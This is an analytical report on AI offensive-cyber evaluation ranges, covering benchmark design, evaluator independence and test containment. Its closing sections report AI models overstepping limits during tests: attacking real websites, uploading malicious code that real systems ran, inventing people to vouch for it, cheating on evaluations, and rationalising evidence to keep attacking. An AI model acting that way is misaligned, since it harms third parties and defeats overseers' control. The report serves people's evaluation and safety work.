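The bands, which run from Easy to Elite, don't consistently match what models find difficult. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. The totals are still good evidence that Astra is much stronger than Sol, but a buyer should give little weight to a claim that a model solved a "Hard" challenge.

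Companies also patch flaws in real products, and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore dates each version of the benchmark, which it calls a snapshot, and warns against comparing models unless they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%, on an earlier snapshot. It solved 15% on the later one, so someone comparing the two scores might wrongly think the model had improved.

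A test's result can depend on the exact day it is run. In one challenge, Sol had to escape from a sandboxed program. The program's developers had added a bug fix to its public code 55 minutes before the test began, and Sol guessed that the fix closed a security hole still open in the installed version. It had a working attack about five hours after the fix appeared. A day earlier, Sol wouldn't have had this clue, and four days later the developers released a version with the fix.

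### Why networks came later

When Irregular launched FrontierCyber, it listed richer networks as future work. A model would have to move between machines in these networks using logins it found along the way. Irregular also planned challenges in which the model must avoid setting off alarms.

Irregular didn't explain why these would come later. One likely reason is that anyone who buys a phone also gets the flaws its makers left in it by mistake, while many of an office network's weaknesses are passwords and permissions that its administrators chose. Someone building a network from scratch has to choose these too, which is very close to planting a route for the attacker. The builder could instead copy a real firm's network, mistakes included, but few firms would agree to that. Dozens of connected machines are also harder to reset than one phone.

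FrontierCyber had grown by the time Irregular tested Astra, but the three discoveries it described were still in a database, a browser and a phone. A buyer who wants to know whether a model could take over an office network needs a different test.

Irregular runs test networks for AI developers. Its paper *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company's staff study real incidents, map the choices the attackers had, and build new networks around similar choices. The networks contain monitoring tools that respond to attacks, and simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. In some scenarios, the model has to get a password from a recording of a meeting. The networks run in containers, which AISI avoided for its own ranges, so a buyer who wants to test models on Windows office networks should ask how Irregular simulates them.

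The company keeps these scenarios private, but models can now solve most of them anyway. In November 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model had solved any of its scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex also completed none, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Sol then solved seven of eleven at least once, and Astra solved nine of ten, with an average success rate of 59%. Within about a year, scenarios that no model had solved became almost too easy to be a useful test.

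Models have made less progress at staying hidden. On Irregular's short exercises, Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it evaded detection only 52% of the time, up from 51% for Sol. A defended range will therefore probably stay useful longer than an undefended one of the same size.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, solved nothing in either FrontierCyber or CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It often got through reconnaissance or an early attack but failed to complete the full chain.

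### A scale for ordering a network

Anyone who commissions a custom network has to tell the builder how difficult to make it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a scale for this. The builder divides the intrusion into steps and scores each one, usually from 0 to 10, on five skills: finding flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. The step's overall score is

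ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4),

where c₁ to c₅ are the five scores. The hardest skill largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 for exploitation and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall, and one that scores 3.0 for both gets 3.7. The builder combines the steps with the same kind of formula, then adds up to two points for the planning needed to hold the operation together.

Irregular scored a scenario that MITRE had assembled from public reports about APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The scenario scored 5.4, in the middle of the medium band, and its hardest step scored only 3.4. This suggests that "uses the methods of a hostile state" is a poor way to specify difficulty. But the scenario includes only what is publicly known about APT29, and the group may have more difficult methods that it keeps for better-defended targets.

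The scale measures difficulty for people, so a step gets a higher score if the attacker has to search many sources, even though a model may read them all in a few minutes. Irregular also calls the scale subjective, and a builder who scores their own network has an incentive to inflate the scores. A buyer could ask a second firm to score the network without seeing the builder's scores.

### Ranges for rent

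SpecterOps rents out networks of many machines. It offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds custom ones. It hosts the ranges itself and can run several copies at once, which matters to a buyer who needs 50 runs before a model's release date. Every scenario has a known path to completion, so the buyer can compare the model's progress with that of human testers.

The firm takes its planted weaknesses from clients' networks, so a real administrator made each mistake. This partly solves the problem of basing a test on an invented office. But the staff may have combined mistakes from different clients, and their selection favours attack routes that worked for human professionals.

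Hack The Box, a company best known for training human hackers, offers a product called AI Range. BetaNews' *New AI cyber range launches to test autonomous AI agents* describes thousands of attack and defence targets that change over time, with scoring against public frameworks such as ATT&CK. The product is intended for businesses, security providers and government teams that want to know how an AI agent performs under pressure or alongside human staff, which is somewhat different from finding out whether a model is dangerous. A buyer also can't tell from "thousands of targets" whether they form a connected network or are separate exercises.

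The company reported that in a 2025 contest between AI agents and human teams, the agents solved 95% of the easiest challenges but did much worse than the humans on problems with several steps. Models have improved a lot since then.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had a lot of trouble with the ready-made labs in PRO Labs, an older Hack The Box product that restricted logs and defenders. Buyers should ask whether AI Range has the same restrictions.

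Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues got further with unpublished defended networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. They also tried a smaller AI model as the defender, which a firm could run on its own machines without sending data to another company. On the technology company's network, this model detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had. But it locked itself out and never changed the stolen passwords, and the attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender. A buyer of a "defended" range should therefore check how well the defender responds after detecting an attack.

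The researchers argue that AI defenders will keep ranges difficult, because the defender improves whenever the attacker does. This is plausible, but a changing defender makes comparisons over time harder. If the 2027 attacker succeeds against the 2027 defender as often as the 2026 attacker did against the 2026 defender, the buyer can't tell whether attacking models have become more dangerous. The buyer could solve this by keeping an unchanged copy of the 2026 defender and testing new attackers against it as well.

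### The free range from Fudan University

AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is free to download, and anyone can inspect it. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build it. Of its 110 web vulnerabilities, 18 were unknown to the public when the researchers collected them, 56 were already public, and the researchers added the other 36 themselves. In the blogging software WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function that a model can reach only after getting into the administration pages.

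Of the 156 machines in the eight networks, only 43 are on a planted route, and the other 113 are decoys. Some machines restart occasionally, so a model loses its access unless it has arranged a way back in. Some have anti-virus software, and in a few networks an AI defender reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. To prove it controls a machine, the model must leave a marker file there, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights.

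Liu and colleagues gave each system 150 steps per web application and 500 per network, with a two-hour limit. Without hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the networks over three attempts. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the scores rise to 28.2% and 43.9%. With differences this large, a buyer who pays for a single run could easily get a misleading result.

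The tests also showed where the models failed. On the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the front page but only 11% of those that were six away. In one network, the models broke into the company's wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so they never found the route to the source code and the next machine. GPT-5.5 also found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, so a network with a planted route can still reveal flaws its builders didn't know about.

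However, the range has no Windows domain (a group of machines managed through Microsoft's central directory), no phishing and no attacks on cloud accounts, all of which matter in a typical office. It is a cheap way to decide whether to run a more expensive test on a model, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that the model is safe.

### Ready-made or custom, open or secret

A ready-made range is available immediately and may come with results from other models. A custom one can match the buyer's question much more closely, but it takes time to build, and at first nobody knows what a good score is. Buyers can also combine the two. The water utility in the earlier example could rent an ordinary office network and pay a builder only for the gateway and the controls behind it.

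A public range is easier to check but also easier for models to memorise. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. The company built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory can't explain all of its ability, but the public test could no longer measure how good the model was.

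David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and called such benchmarks "useless". Slater sells an alternative, and "useless" goes too far, since an old benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models. AgentCyberRange is also public, which weakens it as a test. Its full dataset has been online since mid-2026, so any model trained later may have been trained on it.

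Even secret ranges can leak through the developer's logs of the runs, so the contract should forbid training on those logs. A buyer can also take an open range and privately change the passwords, the flaws and the location of the valuable data. Outsiders can still check the general design, but a model can't just recall the answer.

Whether to plant a route depends largely on what the buyer wants to conclude from a failure. Suppose a model would succeed in 30% of runs if a route existed. With a planted route, it would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so ten failures would be strong evidence that its success rate is below 30%. If nobody planted a route and the chance that a usable one exists is only 50%, ten failures would happen about 51% of the time and would be weak evidence. Irregular deals with this by using many challenges, which a buyer with a single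 network can't do. However, a success is more convincing on an unplanted target, because the model found a weakness that nobody had prepared for it.

### Who pays the tester

Evaluators often depend on the companies whose models they test. Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in its reports on Sol and Astra it thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. *A Frontier Fortnight*, also by Irregular, describes the firm as a "trusted partner" in several model releases. An evaluator in this position could lose business by writing a damaging report.

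That doesn't mean Irregular's results are wrong. Its conclusion that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems doesn't seem to favour OpenAI. But a reputation for ability can also help sell a model, and Irregular sells tests, so it benefits when people believe that the older ones are too easy. These incentives could bias results in different directions, and a buyer can't assume that the biases cancel out.

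*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, covers evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that AI companies not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, that no payment depend on the findings, and that funding continue after an unflattering report. A firm that tests a developer's models and also sells that developer other security services might not meet the condition on other business.

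*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, for asking only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the test. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can answer no. In one assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a team member was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the form still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR doesn't seem to have hidden this, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as the source.

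Scientific journals often ask about earlier ties as well. *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites, counts interests from the previous 48 months. A buyer could copy that rule and add pending job offers and investments by the developer's competitors. Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026, had taken investment from Anthropic the year before. Anthropic may have no influence over Goodfire's work, but readers of the assessment would want to know about the investment.

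Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure developers can exert by controlling access to their models. Outside testing still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so an evaluator who annoys a developer may not get its next model. When a hospital or insurer pays for its own test, the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's fees but still faces pressure over access. The evaluator can test a released model through an ordinary account, but the model's safeguards may stop the test. At Fudan, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, which the researchers left out of its score. Normally, only the developer can provide a closed model with reduced safeguards.

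If a government runs the test instead, the pressure comes from officials rather than developers. CAISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but officials were still able to stop it from publishing its evaluations.

### Checking a closed range

Private builders' claims about realism are mostly advertising. SpecterOps calls its ranges neutral, Hack The Box says its ranges mirror large companies' networks, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom work for CYBER RANGES, call that firm's networks "military-grade". These descriptions may be fair, but no outsider has published a comparison of any of these ranges with a real network.

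Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how a firm handles its mistakes. Faulty test set-ups at Irregular let models attack real companies. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later published a review, but "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. AISI, a state body, was more open about unsanctioned activity in its own tests. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

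A closed private range is about as hard for outsiders to judge as the NSA's classified benchmark, but a private supplier can legally agree to an inspection. Before paying in full, the buyer could have an experienced network administrator spend a day on the range, looking for anything a working office wouldn't have. A penetration tester who hasn't seen the design could also attack it and note anything that revealed it was a test. Neither of them would have to publish the attack route through the range.

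The contract should also give the buyer complete logs of every run, including failed ones, and a stored copy of the network for testing later models. The buyer should settle in advance what it may publish, which should include at least the number of machines, the defences, the number of runs, the token budget, and who paid.

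## Building ranges jointly: the British experience from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The best-documented government-backed target networks belong to AISI, Britain's state evaluator, which built them with help from a private firm. AISI has published results for three. The Last Ones imitates a company's office network, Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and the ordinary computers in front of it, and Zero Energy, announced on 1 December 2026, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. If only a government can make a test realistic, these ranges should contain something that a private builder couldn't have supplied.

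### Who did what

SpecterOps helped design and build the early ranges. It quotes AISI's thanks on its sales page and in a brochure published in April (SpecterOps, 2026). AISI still had only two ranges in May, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so the thanks almost certainly refer to The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

AISI evidently had outside help building its own ranges. Hiring a firm whose staff break into corporate networks for a living was one way to deal with the shortage of skilled people that Ghanem had described.

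The firm says it bases its scenarios on private knowledge of attacks on its clients' networks. There is no public evidence that the first two ranges also drew on secret intelligence. In its April post on the results, AISI referred readers to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for security advice but didn't credit it with any part in the design.

The NCSC contributed to Zero Energy. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, so its staff may know things about hostile intelligence services that companies don't. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says the institute built its newer ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC, which leaves the NCSC's role unclear. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives more detail from AISI's technical report, which says that AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review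 its security architecture.

No public account suggests that an NCSC reviewer used secret knowledge, and any large company could buy or set up the defences that AISI has described. A reviewer could still have used such knowledge without outsiders noticing, for example by insisting on a defence that hostile spies find troublesome. The security review probably made Zero Energy harder to break into by removing weaknesses, but that did not necessarily make it more like a typical firm's network.

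AISI, a state body that could consult an intelligence agency, still hired a private firm, SpecterOps, for the British ranges. This gives little support to the idea that building them required secret knowledge, though it doesn't show whether SpecterOps would have built something as good without AISI. The NCSC's most practical help may have been with test security, which it helped AISI tighten after an incident that AISI reported in August, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

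SpecterOps also has a tie to one of the developers. On 5 November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would bring one of OpenAI's security products to its customers. Five days later, AISI began testing an OpenAI model on the range that SpecterOps had helped to build. There is no sign that the partnership affected the result, and AISI published the findings itself. Still, the firm knew the network's design while doing business with the company whose models would attack it. Anyone who hires a range builder should ask about such ties and forbid the builder from sharing the design with developers.

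### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with a foothold and has to follow a planted route to a full takeover. The route has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Because the designers know the route, they can score even a failed run by how far it gets. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Its seven failed runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged. Most of the gap between the two models came from the three runs that Mythos completed.

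At the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By then GPT-5.5, which the public could use, nearly matched Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted.

Neither Mythos nor GPT-5.5 could finish Cooling Tower, AISI's infrastructure range, although it has only seven steps. Mythos got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the range, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 did too, so the result is poor evidence about their ability to attack industrial equipment. The first obstacle was the kind of computer that any office has, even though supporters of the argument for states put special weight on infrastructure.

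In mid-May AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so a model had now finished both of AISI's ranges. GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones was now 3 of 10, a change of one run, which is too small to mean much. The improvement in Mythos matters more, because its success rate on The Last Ones doubled without a new model release. Anthropic had only given AISI a newer version of the same model. A buyer should record the exact model version in every test, because the name alone doesn't identify it.

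These results also show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. The range with seven steps was solved later than the one with 32, though only by a month.

Running the tests is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Ten runs at the highest of these prices cost about $850, so an evaluator that has already paid for a range has little reason to stop at one or two.

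### The defences that were missing

AISI acknowledged that its first ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The ranges were also small, and the attacker started inside the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone told it to and gave it access.

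AISI had wanted ranges with defences from the start. In the February 2025 talk, Ghanem listed defensive tools among the things that custom ranges would add, but in July 2026 AISI still described its ranges as lacking them. For most of that time this hardly mattered, because no model could finish even an undefended range. After Mythos finished one, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It planned to add active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

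### Zero Energy's design

With Zero Energy, AISI and SpecterOps tried to build a network with no way in. They divided it into three groups of machines and accounts, one each for the company's ordinary business, computer management, and research. Each group has its own Microsoft directory, so an attacker who controls one doesn't automatically control the others.

Staff use a single login for many services. Software on individual machines looks for malicious activity and can act without a person. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them to make it harder to tamper with. Administrators have a separate computer for their most sensitive work, to avoid leaving their logins on ordinary laptops, as happened in the simple office example.

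The designers also worked through who might attack the company and how, and experts reviewed the result. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's report on the experiment, describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route through such a network when nobody has planted one.

The model was supposed to start outside the company, on a machine loaded with standard hacking tools, with no login to any of the company's systems. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research group's Windows machines, and it had to prove success by recovering a particular administrator's stored password secret. AISI told it nothing else. Irregular does something similar with hidden strings in FrontierCyber. Because only the proof is fixed, testers can recognise a successful attack even if it takes a route they didn't foresee.

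Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November.

### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
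| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but it was an outlier. The median run took almost three times as long. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison doesn't show how the model compares with human attackers.

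GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also calls for caution, since AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. On The Last Ones, testers could have seen whether it stopped at step 5 or step 30. A network with no planted route has no set steps for measuring progress, so a failure there is harder to interpret.

AISI was most struck that the two Astra models treated the network as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. Differences between the ranges may partly explain the change. On The Last Ones, a model could get through by recognising weaknesses the designers had left for it, so it had less reason to do original research. But Sol faced the same network as the Astra models and made no progress, which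 suggests AISI is at least partly right.

OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own models, rating GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework, in a system card published on 17 November. One criterion for this rating is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. AISI said its results supported the rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra.

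Irregular's result seems to differ from AISI's. It found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", yet the same model beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two evaluators probably meant different things by "hardened". Irregular's hardest challenges mostly involve single products whose code experts have examined for years. Zero Energy is a whole network, which an attacker may be able to breach by combining lesser weaknesses. It was also easier than AISI had intended. A buyer who asks for a hardened target network should list the defences, because the word alone is ambiguous.

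### An accidental foothold

The most important flaw in the test was a misconfigured router on the range, which let the models reach protected services inside the company without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no login, so they were roughly in the position of an intruder who has plugged a laptop into a network socket in the company's office but doesn't know any passwords. AISI described this as assumed compromise, meaning that the test in effect began with an attacker already inside.

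The results therefore show what the models could do once inside the network, which is most of an intrusion, but not that they could have broken in from outside. The Last Ones begins with a foothold by design, so the mistake made the two tests more alike than AISI had planned.

The router misconfiguration should count as a defect in Zero Energy, even though real companies often make the same mistake, because AISI wanted to test a network with good defences and the error was in the test infrastructure. If builders' mistakes counted as realism, buyers would have no grounds to object to any of them.

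The NCSC's review didn't prevent the error, which may have happened after the review. Reviewing a design on paper can't reveal that someone will later set up a router wrongly. A buyer should pay for a second check once the network is running. Any competent security tester can do this by starting with the same access as the model and trying to reach things that should be out of reach.

AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version of the range. Some runs will start outside the network and others with a deliberate foothold.

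### Defences that were off or out of date

AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. The protection runs a small virtual machine inside the computer, and it didn't work well in the range because the computers there were themselves virtual machines. Turning it off may have made it easier for a model to use one machine's logins to enter another, but the published results don't show how much this helped.

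This fidelity problem affects a government laboratory that runs its range on virtual machines just as it affects a company or a university, because it has nothing to do with secrecy. A builder could probably avoid it by using physical computers for the most important machines, but the range would then cost more and take longer to reset.

The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, so by the time of the tests they were missing at least two of Microsoft's monthly rounds of fixes. This delay is realistic, since many real firms are further behind. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up what the missing fixes were for.

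The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises. Zorz reports that AISI acknowledged that most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage their users' identities, so such a network is unusual. The test network also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most companies. This could make it harder or easier to attack than a real network, because an attacker had fewer openings to try, but also fewer machines to search and nobody who might notice something odd.

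### Nobody was watching

In April, AISI planned three additions: automatic protection software on individual machines, active monitoring, and incident response. Zero Energy had only the first, and no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to them.

The length of the runs suggests how much this could matter. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would have given a security team more than five eight-hour shifts to notice it, disconnect a machine or change a password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have left almost two shifts, and its fastest run less than one. As models get faster, alarms become less useful to a company that checks them only on weekday mornings.

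On the day AISI published, the NCSC wrote that such attacks would probably be detectable. It also warned against concluding that AI can already reliably break into every well-defended organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. But it considered it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its published security standards. The NCSC advises organisations across Britain and sees how they defend themselves, so it is better placed than SpecterOps to make that judgement. The state's knowledge therefore helped interpret the test, whether or not it had helped build the network.

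AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so refusals didn't hide what the models could do. But the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the released product. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity help, and that people who want fewer restrictions must go through extra vetting.

In other respects the test may understate what the models can do. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

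### How long a realistic range stays informative

AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. The first time it used the range, two models solved it in every completed run. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes.

The range was hard enough for the models released that summer, but not for those released in the autumn. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July while AISI was still building the range, failed every attempt.

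In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.1 during a five-month build (2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1). A range designed to be twice as hard as the best models can manage when building starts would therefore be barely hard enough when it opens.

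To stay hard for a further year, the new range would have to be about 12 times as hard as the hardest task today's models can complete (2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12). If those models can only just complete a task that takes an expert 20 hours, such as The Last Ones, the new range would need to take an expert about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The trend comes from short, self-contained exercises, so it may not apply neatly to whole networks. It may also underestimate progress, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than it predicted.

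Keeping Zero Energy secret wouldn't have stopped the models from solving it. The range had never been used before and had no planted answer to leak, so the models had to work out a solution. They would presumably have solved a classified network of the same difficulty just as quickly, and fewer people would have known that it needed replacing. Private tests have become outdated in the same way, with Irregular's scenarios going from unsolved to almost all solved within about a year.

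A range that the best models always beat can still be useful. On Irregular's short network exercises, Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. The range showed, if only once, a large difference between the models that the easier exercises did not show.

It also separated the two Astra models, though both solved every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper than its predecessor's. Time and cost keep changing after the success rate reaches 100%, so a buyer should have the evaluator record both from the first run.

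Another way to get more use out of a range is to reduce the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit just below that would have stopped about half of its runs before they finished. AISI already does something similar on its short exercises, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can still compare the best models. But a low limit understates what a model can do, and a real attacker with $168 to spend wouldn't keep to it, so the evaluator would have to publish results with and without the limit.

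Old ranges are also still useful for measuring weaker models. In July, three months after Mythos first finished The Last Ones, AISI used the same range to measure open-weight models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

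AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Testing them on Zero Energy could show when that happens. The timing matters because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

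AISI also intends to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which so far has results only for OpenAI's models. To do so, it needs to keep an unchanged copy of the network, including the misconfigured router, alongside the corrected version. Otherwise, if a new model fails, AISI couldn't tell whether the model was weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra or failed because it had to break in from outside.

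A buyer, whether a ministry or an insurer, will get more from a modest network that the builder can alter quickly than from spending the whole budget on an impressive one. The buyer should hold back some money to add responders, cloud accounts or a new starting point when the first version becomes too easy. The contract should name the people who will make those changes, because they may be hard to find five months after the range opens.

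## Keeping a realistic test away from real systems

A model that can break into a copy of a company's network may also break into a real company if the copy is connected to the outside world. Supporters of state ranges can therefore also argue that, even if private firms can build realistic target networks, perhaps only a state has the guarded buildings and isolated networks needed to run tests on them safely. There is some evidence on this from the second half of 2026, when a state evaluator, a private evaluator and an AI developer all had to account for models acting on real systems during tests.

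### What internet access adds

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read manuals, look up newly published flaws and rent servers. A model without internet access has only its own knowledge and whatever the testers have loaded onto its machine, so it may look less capable than it would be if a criminal used it. In Irregular's test, for example, a newly published fix led GPT-5.6 Sol to a way out of a sandboxed program. It would not have seen that fix on a sealed network.

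But the internet is full of real companies, and the testers have told the model to break into systems. They have usually also switched off the filters that block hacking in the public version.

Convincing details in a range also make it easier for a model that strays onto a real company's website to mistake it for part of the exercise. Anthropic reported that one of its research models spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a full replica. Testers therefore can't rely on the model to notice that it has left the range.

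### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. AISI ran seven models on two of its ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't authorised. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

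Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 attempts, or about one in five. Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 attempts, and the remaining five models had none in 44. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused a login token that another company's model had left in public.

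AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt also named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the internet. These faults don't explain every failure, because some runs went wrong even when the model had all the instructions it needed.

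AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and said it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning, because a week before the alarm it had published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In one case that The Decoder described, a model given a misconfigured task had used an outside service to get into AISI's test infrastructure.

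The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the models' network access, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. AISI ran the models inside isolated virtual machines, which protected its other systems from the models but left the rest of the internet exposed.

### A fictional company with a real address

CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that internet access was made available "unintentionally" in its tests. The prompts described the environment to the models as a simulation with no internet connection, and both Irregular and its client, Anthropic, believed this.

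Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise whose fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it. This happened in four runs, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real site in Irregular's tests after the same kind of mix-up. In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

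Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. By September it thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

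### Forms on government websites

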